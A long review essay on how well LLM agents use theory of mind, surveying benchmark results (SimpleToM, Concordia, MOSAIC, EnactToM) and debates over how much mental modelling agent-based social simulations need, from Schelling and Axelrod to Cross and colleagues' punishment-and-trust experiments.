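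Gu and colleagues reminded each LLM of its own answer about awareness by putting that answer back into the prompt. This raised accuracy at predicting behaviour from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 67.0 to 96.9 for Claude. Accuracy at judging behaviour rose to 84.1 per cent for Claude but only 42.2 for GPT-4o. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference to either model.

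In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found a similar pattern in three smaller LLMs. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the character's state of mind in 99.4 per cent of the SimpleToM stories but predicted behaviour correctly in 28.9 per cent, or 63.2 per cent with a reminder. When they gave it answered examples instead, its accuracy rose to 66.0 per cent on predictions but fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent on judgements.

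The exact scores depend on the method. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the LLM assigned to the possible answers. Gu and colleagues had the same LLM write an answer, and reported 88.1 per cent for awareness, 38.5 for behaviour and 54.6 for judgement. Both teams found a large gap between recognising a belief and predicting what someone will do because of it.

Predicting what Mary will do is still what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, because the LLM only answers questions about her. An agent in the shop would also have to decide how to act, for example whether to warn her about the chips.

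### The broken window handle

Lombardi and Lenci made the agents participants in 200 Concordia simulations, 40 for each of five tasks. In each simulation, two characters with randomly assigned personality traits share a scene that ends with a remark the listener could take literally or not, such as a hinted request, an indirect threat or sarcasm. The LLM receives the listener's memories and observations and chooses the listener's next action from four options.

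In one scene, the speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" The handle is broken, and the tasks differ in who knows this:

| Task | Speaker knows | Listener knows | Listener's memory states what the speaker knows | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Explain that the window won't open |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Try to open it |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Explain that the window won't open |
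| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | As in task 1 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treat it as a real question about whether the window can still open |

Lombardi and Lenci describe the LLM's accuracy as consistently low, though they show it only in a chart, without stating the percentages for each task. They found no clear pattern across the tasks. The LLM did no better when the listener's memory explicitly stated the second-order belief, for example that Mark knows that Kyle knows about the window. They conclude that the LLM relies on statistical patterns in its training text and does not reason about beliefs.

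However, low accuracy on the first three tasks suggests a more basic failure than a lack of theory of mind, because the listener can respond correctly without considering what the speaker knows. It only has to recognise the request, then explain the problem if it knows about the handle and try the window if it doesn't. The speaker's knowledge changes the right response only in task 5. An LLM that gets this task wrong has failed to use a belief rather than to infer it, because the listener already has that knowledge in its memory.

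Some people might get task 5 wrong too. If you and a friend both know that the window handle is broken and she asks whether you can open the window, she may well want you to try anyway. Lombardi and Lenci report no human scores, so it is hard to say how much the LLM's choices differ from people's.

The LLM also had trouble generating the consequences of actions. After each choice, Concordia's game master summarised what had happened and worked out how it affected each character. The LLM then rated how well these effects fitted the scene and the characters' beliefs, on a scale from 1 to 5, and two expert annotators checked the ratings. The highest average rating was 2.11. In one case, the game master's summary omitted a character's belief about his sister, and the effect it then generated made no sense in the original scene. This is a serious problem for a simulation because an agent could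 act sensibly on a belief and then receive a nonsensical account of the result, and the other agents would form their own beliefs from that account.

Lombardi and Lenci attribute these results to GPT-4 in their abstract, but their methods section lists GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, which they used in November 2024. GPT-4o-mini did much worse than GPT-4 in Gu and colleagues' test, predicting behaviour correctly 40.6 per cent of the time against 63.0 per cent. Lombardi and Lenci's experiment is good evidence that putting a weak LLM in a detailed social scene, and even writing out everyone's beliefs for it, does not make it act on those beliefs. It provides little evidence about how today's leading LLMs would respond to the request.

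### Guiding and misleading a partner

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested agents that have to influence each other through movement as well as speech. The agents were vision-language models, which are LLMs that also process images. The test, MOSAIC, is unrelated to the social network simulator of the same name.

Two agents stand in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent, Marie, knows which box it is, and the other, the participant, has to find out. For ten rounds, both agents can walk, turn and change their facial expressions, and in rounds 3, 6 and 9 the participant asks Marie a question. At the end, the box nearer to the participant opens. If the participant is equally far from both boxes, neither box opens.

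Marie is either helping the participant or trying to keep the reward from him, and the prompt also specifies how much theory of mind she should use. In the simpler setting, she acts on her own preferences without considering how he will interpret her behaviour, so if she is competing with him, she should walk straight to the reward and reveal where it is. In the more advanced setting, she considers his beliefs, and when competing she should lead him to the wrong box. Yan and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of the four combinations and measured how often the expected outcome occurred.

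None of the eleven vision-language models did significantly better than 50 per cent in any of the four conditions. Changing the level of theory of mind in the prompt had no reliable effect on their behaviour. With three of the models, the participant usually failed to reach either box. With others, it tended to go to the same side of the room wherever the reward was.

Yan and colleagues traced the failures to Marie's signals and the participant's response to them. Most models playing Marie did not clearly indicate the right box by where they walked or looked. InternVL 14B did when it was helping, but the participant, run by the same model, did not follow its signals. In one trial with Qwen 8B, Marie correctly told the participant that the light box held the treasure. But his recorded preference between the boxes stayed at zero, and he took a single step towards the dark one, as he did in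 other trials regardless of where the treasure was.

The same team's earlier system, PCM-LLM, did much better. It uses an LLM for conversation, while a separate program tracks both agents' beliefs and preferences and chooses the movements and expressions. In cooperative trials, the expected outcome occurred 90 per cent of the time in the simpler setting and 84 per cent in the more advanced one. When Marie was competing, it occurred 92 per cent of the time in the simpler setting and 70 per cent in the advanced one, where she had to deceive. These results show that the task is possible and that an explicit link between belief and action is enough to do it, but not that such a link is necessary. Yan and colleagues present the system as a reference point, not as a fair competitor.

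The title *Belief Without Behavior* slightly overstates the results. A participant that never reaches a box may have trouble with walking rather than with beliefs. Images also seem to have distracted at least one model. When Yan and colleagues replaced what InternVL 8B saw with a blank picture, its movements in one cooperative condition pointed to the reward much more consistently (0.56 instead of 0.04, on a scale where 1 is always right and −1 always wrong). The scoring can also penalise an agent for showing more theory of mind than required. If Marie misleads her competitor when the prompt calls for the simpler setting, the trial counts as a failure. Yan and colleagues tested no people and only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, so we cannot judge from their results how the largest LLMs would do.

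### Stronger models and written reasoning

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro. Teams of agents carry out tasks in a simulated house, such as putting an object on a cabinet that only one of them can identify. Each agent can enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. To check that the difficulty came from the divided information, Juneja and colleagues first gave every agent all the private facts and kept only the tasks the agents could then complete.

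On the harder half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, and models succeeded in only 3 to 8 per cent of single attempts. When asked afterwards what another agent knew, they were right 45.0 per cent of the time on average. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one.

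These numbers alone do not show that the models failed to act on what they knew. A lower success rate on tasks than on questions is expected, because a task requires several good decisions in a row and a question requires one correct answer. On the easier half, Gemini Pro did better on the tasks, completing 39.2 per cent of them and answering 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues also generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed, which makes very low scores likely. The audit of failures is better evidence, because it identifies moments when an agent had a fact its partner needed and did not pass it on in time.

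Other research suggests that reasoning in writing before acting narrows the gap. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, and its regret at rock, paper, scissors was only 0.07. It predicted the opponent's moves just 63.7 per cent of the time when asked, so it played much better than those predictions would have allowed. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that responded to its moves. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moved around a simple grid, and their actions fitted their beliefs better after they had reasoned, even though the researchers could read those beliefs from the network less precisely at that point.

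In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open LLMs play games with hidden information, such as a form of poker, and trained probes to read the hidden facts from the LLMs' internal activity. The probes were usually more accurate than the LLMs' own answers to questions about the same facts. Playing the best move given the beliefs the probes found would have raised the LLMs' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. Writing these beliefs into the prompt made the LLMs' actions follow them more closely but did not consistently improve their results.

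This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that the decisions of capable LLMs fit their stated beliefs. But some of the LLMs they tested were stronger, and they spelled out the stakes or the threshold for each decision in the prompt, whereas a poker player has to work out what follows from an opponent's probable card. Nora's decision is more like poker in this respect, because her prompt doesn't include an instruction to speak to Ben if he hasn't heard about the party.

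### Finding where the inference is lost

Nora might let Ben leave for at least three reasons. Perhaps nothing prompted the LLM to consider what he knows, although it could have inferred from the scene that he hasn't heard. It may have made that inference without it affecting her decision. Or it may be unable to make the inference.

The evidence so far suggests that the failures have different causes. Reminders helped so much in SimpleToM that many of the wrong predictions probably occurred because the LLM hadn't considered the character's awareness. Llama 3 played badly even with its opponent's next move in the prompt, so its problem was using the information. Saxena and colleagues asked three LLMs about how people's mental states change over time. Even with a table of the correct mental states, the LLMs answered only 14.5 to 42.2 per cent of the questions correctly. They evidently had trouble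 reasoning from one mental state to another, which neither a reminder nor better information would fix.

A researcher could separate the three explanations by saving the simulation just before Ben reaches the door and running it many times from that point. In some runs, Nora's prompt would stay unchanged. In others, the program would ask her in a separate request whether Ben knows about the party, then add her answer to the prompt for her next action. In a third set of runs, it would add the correct answer, whatever she had said.

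| When asked | With her own answer in the prompt | With the correct answer in the prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Tells Ben | Tells Ben | Nothing prompted the inference |
| Right | Lets him leave | Lets him leave | The inference does not reach the decision |
| Wrong | Lets him leave | Tells Ben | She could not infer what he knows |

The added sentence might work just by drawing attention to Ben. Gu and colleagues point out that their reminders also alerted the LLM that mental states might be relevant. The researcher should therefore include runs in which the sentence is about something unimportant, such as whether Ben knows that the hall has a new roof, and runs in which he has already heard about the party. If Nora tells him about the party even when he has already heard about it, she is responding to the mention of it and not to what he knows.

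An LLM can also make an inference without writing it down, and asking it a question may prompt an inference it would not otherwise have made. To test whether an unwritten inference affects Nora's action, a researcher could alter the LLM's internal representation of Ben's belief while it is choosing that action. If Nora then behaves as though Ben knew about the party, that representation was affecting her decision. In the grid experiment, editing the written reasoning redirected the agents' choices much more than editing a hidden representation did. But the hidden representation was of how decisive the agent was, not what another agent believed, so the result doesn't show whether Nora's silent inferences would affect what she does.

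Nora also needs a reason and a way to act. A shy character might know that Ben hasn't heard and still say nothing, as a shy person might. *ToMAS* (2026), which studies breakdowns in teams of LLM agents, warns that some apparent failures of theory of mind are really problems with tools or communication rules. Before concluding anything from Nora's silence, the researcher should check that she wants Ben at the party and that the program will deliver her message before he leaves.

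## Whether a simulated society needs agents that model one another

A researcher may only want to know how many people come to the party, not whether Nora speaks to Ben. If the rule "one in three of those who leave early hears about it in time" predicts attendance equally well, the researcher gains nothing by having Nora think about what Ben believes. Well before LLMs existed, social scientists disagreed about how much of a mind to give simulated people, and the arguments on both sides still apply.

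### Segregation on sixteen squares

Schelling's segregation model is the standard example of how much a simulation can do with very simple agents. Schelling used a larger board, but a version with sixteen squares is small enough to follow by hand. The grid has six Xs and six Os, and the dots are empty squares. An agent's neighbours are the agents directly above, below, left and right of it. An agent is content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and discontented if it has no neighbours. The program goes through the squares row by row from the top left. A discontented agent moves to the first empty square, in the same order, where it would be content.

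```
Start        After 5 moves    After 9 moves
X O . X      O X X X          O X X X
O X O .      O O X .          O O X X
. O X O      . O . O          O O O X
X . O X      X . O X          . . . .
```

At the start, no agent has a neighbour of its own kind. The X in the top left corner has two O neighbours, so it moves to the gap in the top row, where one neighbour in three is an X. The O beside the corner now has only X neighbours, so it moves to the corner that the X left. After nine moves every agent is content, and the grid has split along a diagonal. On average, 72 per cent of an agent's neighbours are now of its own kind. Half of the agents have no neighbours of the other kind, although every agent would have stayed in place with two-thirds of its neighbours of the other kind.

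This pattern needs no theory of mind. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of such work as finding mechanisms that are sufficient to explain a social pattern, and this result identifies one. It does not show that this mechanism divided any particular city. Landlords who refuse some tenants could produce the same map, and so could families who think about their neighbours' intentions and leave because they expect those neighbours to leave.

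The political scientist Robert Axelrod defended simple agents in 1997. He argued that a simulation's complexity should be in its results, not its assumptions, because researchers and their readers can keep track of only so much. When a simple model does something surprising, they can work out why. With a complicated model, they may be unable to tell a discovery from a side effect of some forgotten setting. Axelrod made an exception for simulations meant to forecast a particular system, such as interest rates over the next three months, which may need complicated assumptions to be accurate. His own best-known result involves an agent with very little mind. Around 1980 he ran two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The winner both times was "tit for tat", a program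 that cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move.

Ju and colleagues give Axelrod's worry some experimental support. They took a well-known model of opinions, in which each agent *i* has an opinion *x* between −1 and 1 and listens only to people who roughly agree with it:

xᵢ(t + 1) = average of xⱼ(t) over all neighbours *j* for whom |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

Suppose four people who all know one another hold the opinions −0.8, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. Each includes their own opinion in the average, and ε is 0.3. After one round, two of them are at −0.7 and two at 0.6, and they stay there. If they had listened to everyone, all four would have moved to −0.05. The limit on whom they listen to produces polarisation instead of consensus, again without any theory of mind.

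Ju and colleagues then had LLM agents with personas do the same thing by reading and writing posts. They found prompts that approximated the intended behaviour, but small changes in wording, and even extra spaces, could change the results. This makes it hard to tell which assumption produced an outcome. Newer LLMs may be less sensitive than those of 2024. Ju and colleagues also acknowledge that simple opinion models, though easy to understand, often fail to reproduce what happens in the real world.

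### A thousand people, simulated one at a time

A different argument against partner models comes from simulations that include detailed information about each person but nothing about anyone else's mind. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a participant, a program puts that person's information, except their answers to the questions being tested, in a prompt and tells an LLM (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version) to answer as that person would.

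The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. For the games, Park and colleagues measured the distance between the simulated and real choices on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the prompt contains | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
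| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| (The real person, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent of the survey answers, so demographic details alone added almost nothing. The interview added a lot, and most of that benefit remained when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of the transcript; the agents still matched 67.1 per cent of answers. The often-quoted figure of 85 per cent, given in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), comes from an earlier version of the study and measures accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The equivalent for the combined prompt is now about 92 per cent (72.8 ÷ 79.5).

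A researcher who wants to predict survey answers can evidently do quite well without agents that model one another, but these simulated people never interact. Park and colleagues warn that even accurate simulations of individuals can produce an inaccurate picture of the population. The simulated answers were still less varied than the real ones and more closely tied to political ideology.

The interviews did not help in the games, the part of the study in which other people matter. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations. The lack of a partner model could explain some of the simulations' error, since how much to entrust to a stranger depends on what you expect the stranger to do. It would not explain any error in the dictator game, one of the five, in which a player decides how much money to give away and has nobody's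 reaction to predict. The simulated players were also, on average, too inclined to choose whatever earned the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They did not test whether a partner model would have reduced the error.

### Social action that runs through minds

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi put the opposing case in their book *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995). They accepted that patterns such as Schelling's can arise without anyone intending them. But they thought that much of social life works through what people believe and want, including what they believe about each other, so a model that leaves this out cannot explain how society influences individuals. Max Weber had made a similar distinction much earlier. He did not count a crowd opening umbrellas at once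 as social action, because everyone is responding to the rain. He did count two cyclists swerving to avoid each other, because each takes account of what the other is doing.

Norms were Conte and Castelfranchi's central case. If a modeller made queue-jumping impossible, the agents would form perfect queues. But the model could not show how newcomers learn that there is a queue, why someone late for a train might jump it, or why the others would be angry. To show these things, a model needs agents that can recognise that others expect something of them and then decide whether to comply.

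*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* makes a related case against LLM agents that merely sound right. It imagines a town meeting about flood insurance where agents playing rural residents, urban planners, coastal residents and low-income renters all come to support the same subsidy plan. They talk about "equity" and "resilience" but never mention that people might lose their homes or their income from the land. A council could mistake this agreement for public support, even though no agent had considered how the plan would affect the person it represents.

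The paper proposes an alternative called GenMinds, which represents each person's reasoning as a graph. An LLM interviews people about why they hold their views and converts the answers into links between causes and effects, each with a direction and a level of confidence. The program combines these links into a network and can then calculate the effect of a change, which a researcher can follow from link to link. In the paper's example, a resident says that transparency about surveillance cameras would help reduce crime, and that people worry less about privacy when they know how the data is used. If the city is fully transparent about the cameras, the probability that the resident is concerned about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that she opposes surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2.

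The paper proposes a framework called RECAP for testing such agents. It would compare an agent's graph with one drawn from real interviews, and check whether the agent's reasoning is consistent and whether its beliefs change sensibly when a premise changes. The paper reports no results. The probabilities in the camera example are illustrative, since two remarks in an interview cannot determine them.

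The paper also answers two objections. The first is that people are inconsistent, so a tidy graph would misrepresent them. The paper replies that agents may contradict themselves if the contradiction has a traceable origin, as human ambivalence usually does. The second is that people, like LLMs, often invent their reasons afterwards. The paper replies that even invented reasons draw on a person's memories, values and ideas about causes.

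GenMinds would give agents structured beliefs, but not necessarily a theory of mind. The resident's graph contains beliefs about cameras, crime and privacy, but none about what her neighbours believe. The method would allow a link from "most people on my street object" to her own view, but the example works without one. The argument that agents need structured beliefs is therefore separate from Conte and Castelfranchi's argument that agents need beliefs about one another.

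### Groups of LLMs as a subject in themselves

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, approach the question from outside this dispute. Psychologists have long argued about whether behaviour depends more on a person's stable traits or on the situation, and interactionists study how the two combine. For an LLM agent, what it learned in training corresponds to traits, and the prompt and conversation so far are the situation. Ferrarotti and colleagues want experiments that separate the effects of the two, and methods for tracing how one agent's behaviour spreads to others.

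They differ from Schelling and Axelrod because an LLM agent can never start with only one rule. It brings a great deal of knowledge about social life that nobody chose to put in the model. They also differ from Conte and Castelfranchi in using a framework that does not require agents to represent each other's minds. In their formal definition, an agent's next state depends on what it observes and what information it has just received from other agents. A model of its partner is one of many things that could connect these inputs to its next state. They cite Ashery and colleagues, who found that a group of LLM agents developed a shared bias that none of the agents had when tested alone. A better model of each agent's thoughts might not have predicted this.

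Ferrarotti and colleagues also have a different subject, since they call for a "sociology of machines" that would study groups of LLM agents as social actors in their own right and not as stand-ins for people. If the agents in the rumour experiment were too polite to gossip, that would be a finding about LLMs for Ferrarotti and colleagues, but a fault in a simulation of a village.

### From crowds to reputations

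The case for giving agents beliefs about other agents' beliefs is much stronger for some social processes than for others. A simulation can reproduce the queue at a stadium gate from positions and speeds alone, because people leaving slow down when someone is in front of them and step into gaps. A bank run can also produce a queue, but a depositor who trusts the bank may still queue to withdraw her savings because she thinks other depositors expect a run.

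Influenza spreads whatever people think, and a catchy tune spreads almost as automatically, so a model of either may need only a fixed chance of passing it on at each meeting. News depends more on what people think. A fixed chance may predict roughly how many villagers hear about a party, but a villager doesn't bother telling people who she thinks already know, and she may keep gossip from someone who would think less of her for repeating it. A model with a fixed chance also can't show what happens when everyone can see who has read a message.

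Reputation can also be simple, as when buyers on a website avoid a seller with a low score without considering anybody's beliefs. In later work, Conte and Mario Paolucci distinguished what an agent thinks of someone from what it thinks people say about him. Maria may know that Ben is honest and still decline to go into business with him because she believes her customers think he is a cheat. Ben would then have to repair his name with the customers, and Maria's good opinion of him would not help much.

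The simplest forms of deception need no theory of mind. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds without believing anything, and a modeller can program an agent to misreport its income one time in ten. But an agent does need a theory of mind to tailor a lie to its listener, as the dishonest car dealer does with his two buyers.

Promises depend on a similar kind of knowledge. When Ben promises to bring the chairs, he wants Nora to believe him, and he knows that if she does, she won't ask anyone else. This is why failing to turn up is worse than never having offered, and why he can reasonably stay at home if he knows that she has found other chairs. An agent programmed to keep nine promises in ten would usually bring the chairs even then.

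People's beliefs about one another can sustain a norm that many of them privately dislike. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students at Princeton were less comfortable with the drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. If students drink partly to fit in, the drinking can persist because each thinks the others approve. A model with only the students' private attitudes would predict much less drinking. It would also predict that telling students the survey's results would change nothing, since the results wouldn't alter their own attitudes.

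None of this shows that such a model has to use LLMs. A modeller could give each student two numbers, one for how much she likes drinking and one for how much she thinks others like it. The second number is a second-order belief, stored as simply as the entries in the marble program, and the model would stay easy to understand, as Axelrod wanted models to be. An LLM becomes more useful when the researcher can't list in advance what people might believe about each other.

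Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, recommend using LLMs inside established modelling software, alongside conventional agents. They also warn that developers train LLMs to avoid conflict and harm, so simulated societies may leave out aggressive or deceitful behaviour found in real ones. That is a particular problem here because deception and damaged reputations are among the processes in which agents' models of one another matter most.

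### How far up the levels it pays to go

Rule-based agents can also have a fairly advanced theory of mind, and because the experimenter writes the rules, it is possible to measure exactly what each level adds. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, did this with four competitive games, the simplest of which was rock, paper, scissors. A zero-order agent expects its opponent to repeat her past moves. A first-order agent puts itself in her place and asks what she expects it to do. A second-order agent allows for her doing the same. Suppose A and B have both just played rock:

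| A's theory of mind | A's reasoning | A plays |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | B will play rock again | Paper |
| First-order | B expects A to repeat rock, so B will play paper | Scissors |
| Second-order | B expects A to play paper, so B will play scissors | Rock |
| Third-order | B expects A to play scissors, so B will play rock | Paper |

The agents also learn. Each has a learning speed between 0 and 1, which is the weight it gives to the latest move relative to its earlier beliefs. If an agent with a learning speed of 0.6 gave paper a probability of 0.3 and its opponent then plays paper, the new probability is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.72. An agent capable of several orders of theory of mind tracks how well each order has predicted its opponent and relies more on the ones that have done well.

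De Weerd and colleagues ran 500 matches of 20 games for each combination of learning speeds. First-order agents beat zero-order opponents on average if their own learning speed was above about 0.1, and second-order agents did almost as well against first-order ones. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order opponents and lost to some slow learners. When fourth-order agents played third-order agents, the faster learner usually won.

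One possible reason, visible in the table, is that with only three moves, third-order reasoning leads back to the same move as zero-order reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues therefore tried a version with five moves, but third-order agents still gained little. They think the real cause is that a second-order opponent's predictions all fail against a third-order agent, so she loses confidence in them and keeps changing her strategy, which makes her hard to predict. Theory of mind helped less in another five-move version, where each move loses to two others. Any prediction then has two equally good replies, so even an agent that understood its opponent perfectly could not always tell which one she would choose.

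The fourth game, Limited Bidding, requires planning. Each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins. On a scale from −1 to 1, second-order agents' average advantage over first-order agents was 0.13 smaller than first-order agents' advantage over zero-order agents. Third-order agents averaged more than 0.1 only against opponents that never learned, and a fourth order added nothing. De Weerd and colleagues found that in simple games such as rock, paper, scissors, an agent seemed to gain more from remembering its opponent's past moves than from representing the opponent's beliefs. In Limited Bidding, theory of mind had benefits that remembering past moves could not provide.

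Most social life is less hostile than these games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information*, two agents trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board of 25 squares. Reaching the goal is worth 500 points, each unused chip is worth 50, and each agent loses a point for every round of bargaining. Neither knows the other's goal. A first-order agent can infer something about its partner's goal from the offers it receives, because no agent would propose a trade that took it further from its own goal. A second-order agent also knows that its partner is reading its offers this way, so it can use an offer to show what it needs or to mislead.

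Each pairing played 1,000 games. Zero-order agents traded surprisingly well as long as both adjusted to the other's offers. But each could do better by refusing to make concessions, and if both refused, they never reached a deal. A first-order agent prevented this breakdown, though its stubborn zero-order partner took most of the benefit. When two second-order agents negotiated, the learning speeds that were best for each agent also produced the largest total for the pair. This is more relevant to social simulation than who wins at rock, paper, scissors, because the agents' level of theory of mind changes the outcome for the group.

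The value of each level depends on the situation. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) found that when agents could make only a single offer, first-order theory of mind was very useful, and a second order helped only with more than two players. They explain that second-order agents could take competing offers into account. They again found little benefit beyond the second order. Since the number of nested models in a town grows quickly with each level, there is little reason to simulate higher orders without evidence that people use them.

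People do not necessarily use a strategy that would benefit them. In de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), people who negotiated with computer agents used second-order reasoning without being told to, if the agent could too. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) cites work on turn-taking games in which people instead started at simpler levels and needed support or training to reach higher ones. A realistic simulated village would probably contain agents that reason at different levels.

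### What would change each side's mind

The evidence would count against a simple model if the model fit past data but wrongly predicted the effect of a change, then became accurate on data not used to build it once its agents represented what others believe. A story in which Nora thinks about Ben is not enough. The drinking custom offers a fair test. Researchers could give some students accurate figures on what others think and leave the rest uninformed. If the informed students drank less while their own attitudes stayed the same, a model with only private attitudes would have failed. Universities have run campaigns of this kind, with mixed results. Axelrod's followers could also reasonably ask whether a single number for what each student thinks others believe is enough, or whether each student needs a separate model of every friend.

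Followers of Conte and Castelfranchi should be troubled if a researcher removed the agents' beliefs about each other from a simulation of norms or reputations, and it still correctly predicted how the group responded to new information, a change in who could see whom, and a new punishment. Those beliefs would then be unnecessary for predicting the processes where they are supposed to matter. A matching final pattern would not be enough to show this, because models with quite different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

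*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* claims that agents without belief graphs cannot simulate how people change their minds. This would be wrong if ordinary LLM agents, given the same interviews, predicted real people's changes of mind as well as agents with belief graphs did, though the graphs might still be easier to inspect. There would be much less reason to pursue Ferrarotti and colleagues' programme if testing single agents were enough to predict what a group of them would do, or if all groups of LLM agents ended up behaving alike. They discuss the second possibility and reply that groups of agents have already produced a range of conventions and divisions.

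## What changes when a theory of mind is added to a simulated society

A researcher can measure what a theory of mind contributes to a simulation by running the same society with and without it and comparing how both versions behave with how people behave. Cross and colleagues did this in Concordia for two well-known experiments on how groups enforce norms. They started with the simplest agent that might work and added a component only when the agents did not behave as the human participants had.

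### Punishing a stranger

In 2016, Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested whether people who punish a selfish stranger gain the trust of others. Their game has two stages. At the start, a player called the Helper has $10 and can share it with a Recipient. In the simulated version, the Helper always keeps everything. A third player, the Signaller, sees this and can pay $2 to take $6 away from the Helper. The Signaller, who lost nothing when the Helper kept the money, does not directly benefit from punishing.

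A new player, the Chooser, then receives some money and decides how much to send to the Signaller. The experimenter triples this amount, and the Signaller decides how much to give back. If the Chooser sends $4, the Signaller receives $12 and can keep it all or return $6, which leaves both better off. The Chooser knows whether the Signaller punished the Helper. In the human experiment, Choosers sent more to punishers, and punishers gave back a larger share, so the extra trust was justified.

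Cross and colleagues ran their agents on GPT-4o. The basic agents, which had neither personas nor a theory-of-mind component, all punished the Helper, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. The researchers then added forty personas with different jobs and temperaments, and some agents stopped punishing. But in a sample of 100, the Choosers sent about the same amount to punishers and non-punishers.

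Adding the theory-of-mind component changed this. Choosers now sent punishers 22 per cent more than they sent non-punishers, in a sample of 400. People show the same pattern.

Punishers also returned more money than non-punishers, with or without the component. The personas alone were enough to make agents treat fairness consistently across the two stages. In a society of agents with only personas, some would therefore be trustworthy and punishing would be a visible sign of it, but no agent would act on that sign.

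The unequal samples weaken the comparison but probably don't invalidate it. The *t* statistic, a common measure of the strength of evidence for a difference, grows with the square root of the sample size when the effect size is fixed. With the component, the difference had a *t* of 6.08. An equally large effect in a sample of 100 would have a *t* of about 6.08 × √(100 ÷ 400) = 3.04, which is normally enough to detect. Without the component, *t* was actually −0.57, slightly in the wrong direction. An effect up to about half as large could have gone undetected in the smaller sample, but one of the same size probably would not have.

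The use of only forty personas matters more. Each must appear about ten times in a sample of 400, and ten runs of one persona provide less information than ten different people would. If one persona distrusts everybody, its distrust is counted about ten times. A safer analysis would calculate how much more each persona sends to punishers and treat the forty differences as the sample.

### Attention or a model of a mind

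Cross and colleagues conclude that agents need an explicit model of their partner to turn a record of punishment into trust. However, their theory-of-mind prompt has the agent consider the partner's state of mind and also repeats a summary of the partner's earlier actions. The basic agent already had this summary but wasn't directed to think about it. The researchers read the reasoning of agents without the theory-of-mind prompt and found that they defaulted to the same level of trust for everyone because nothing had prompted them to consider the partner's past. Any sentence that drew attention to that past might have worked as well.

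To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give every agent the same summary and vary only the request that follows it:

| Request after the summary | Result if attention is enough | Result if the question about minds is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the payments work | No extra trust in punishers | No extra trust in punishers |
| Describe what your partner did and take it into account | Extra trust in punishers | No extra trust in punishers |
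| Describe what your partner thinks and intends, and take it into account | Extra trust in punishers | Extra trust in punishers |

If the middle request worked as well as the last one, the simulation would not need a theory-of-mind prompt to reproduce this result. But the LLM might still think about the partner's motives whenever it thinks about what the partner did. A more demanding test would keep the partner's behaviour the same and change what the partner believed.

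Suppose two Signallers each pay $2 to punish the Helper. One expects the Chooser to hear about it, and the other expects nobody to find out. The experimenter then tells the Chooser what each Signaller did and expected. Someone who only wants to look trustworthy has no reason to punish if nobody will find out, so a Chooser that considers motives should put more trust in the Signaller who expected the punishment to stay secret. A Chooser that follows the rule "send more to punishers" will treat both Signallers alike. The researcher would need to run the same test with people, who may not draw this distinction either.

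Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they had a lot of freedom in writing their prompts by hand, which may limit how far the results generalise. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would reduce this problem. The researchers add one behavioural rule to every agent's description and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. They then repeat the comparison with different wordings of the rule, positions in the description and LLMs. In a game about contributing to a common fund, some wordings of a rule about disliking inequality moved contributions in opposite directions. Moving the same sentence to another part of the description could also change its effect.

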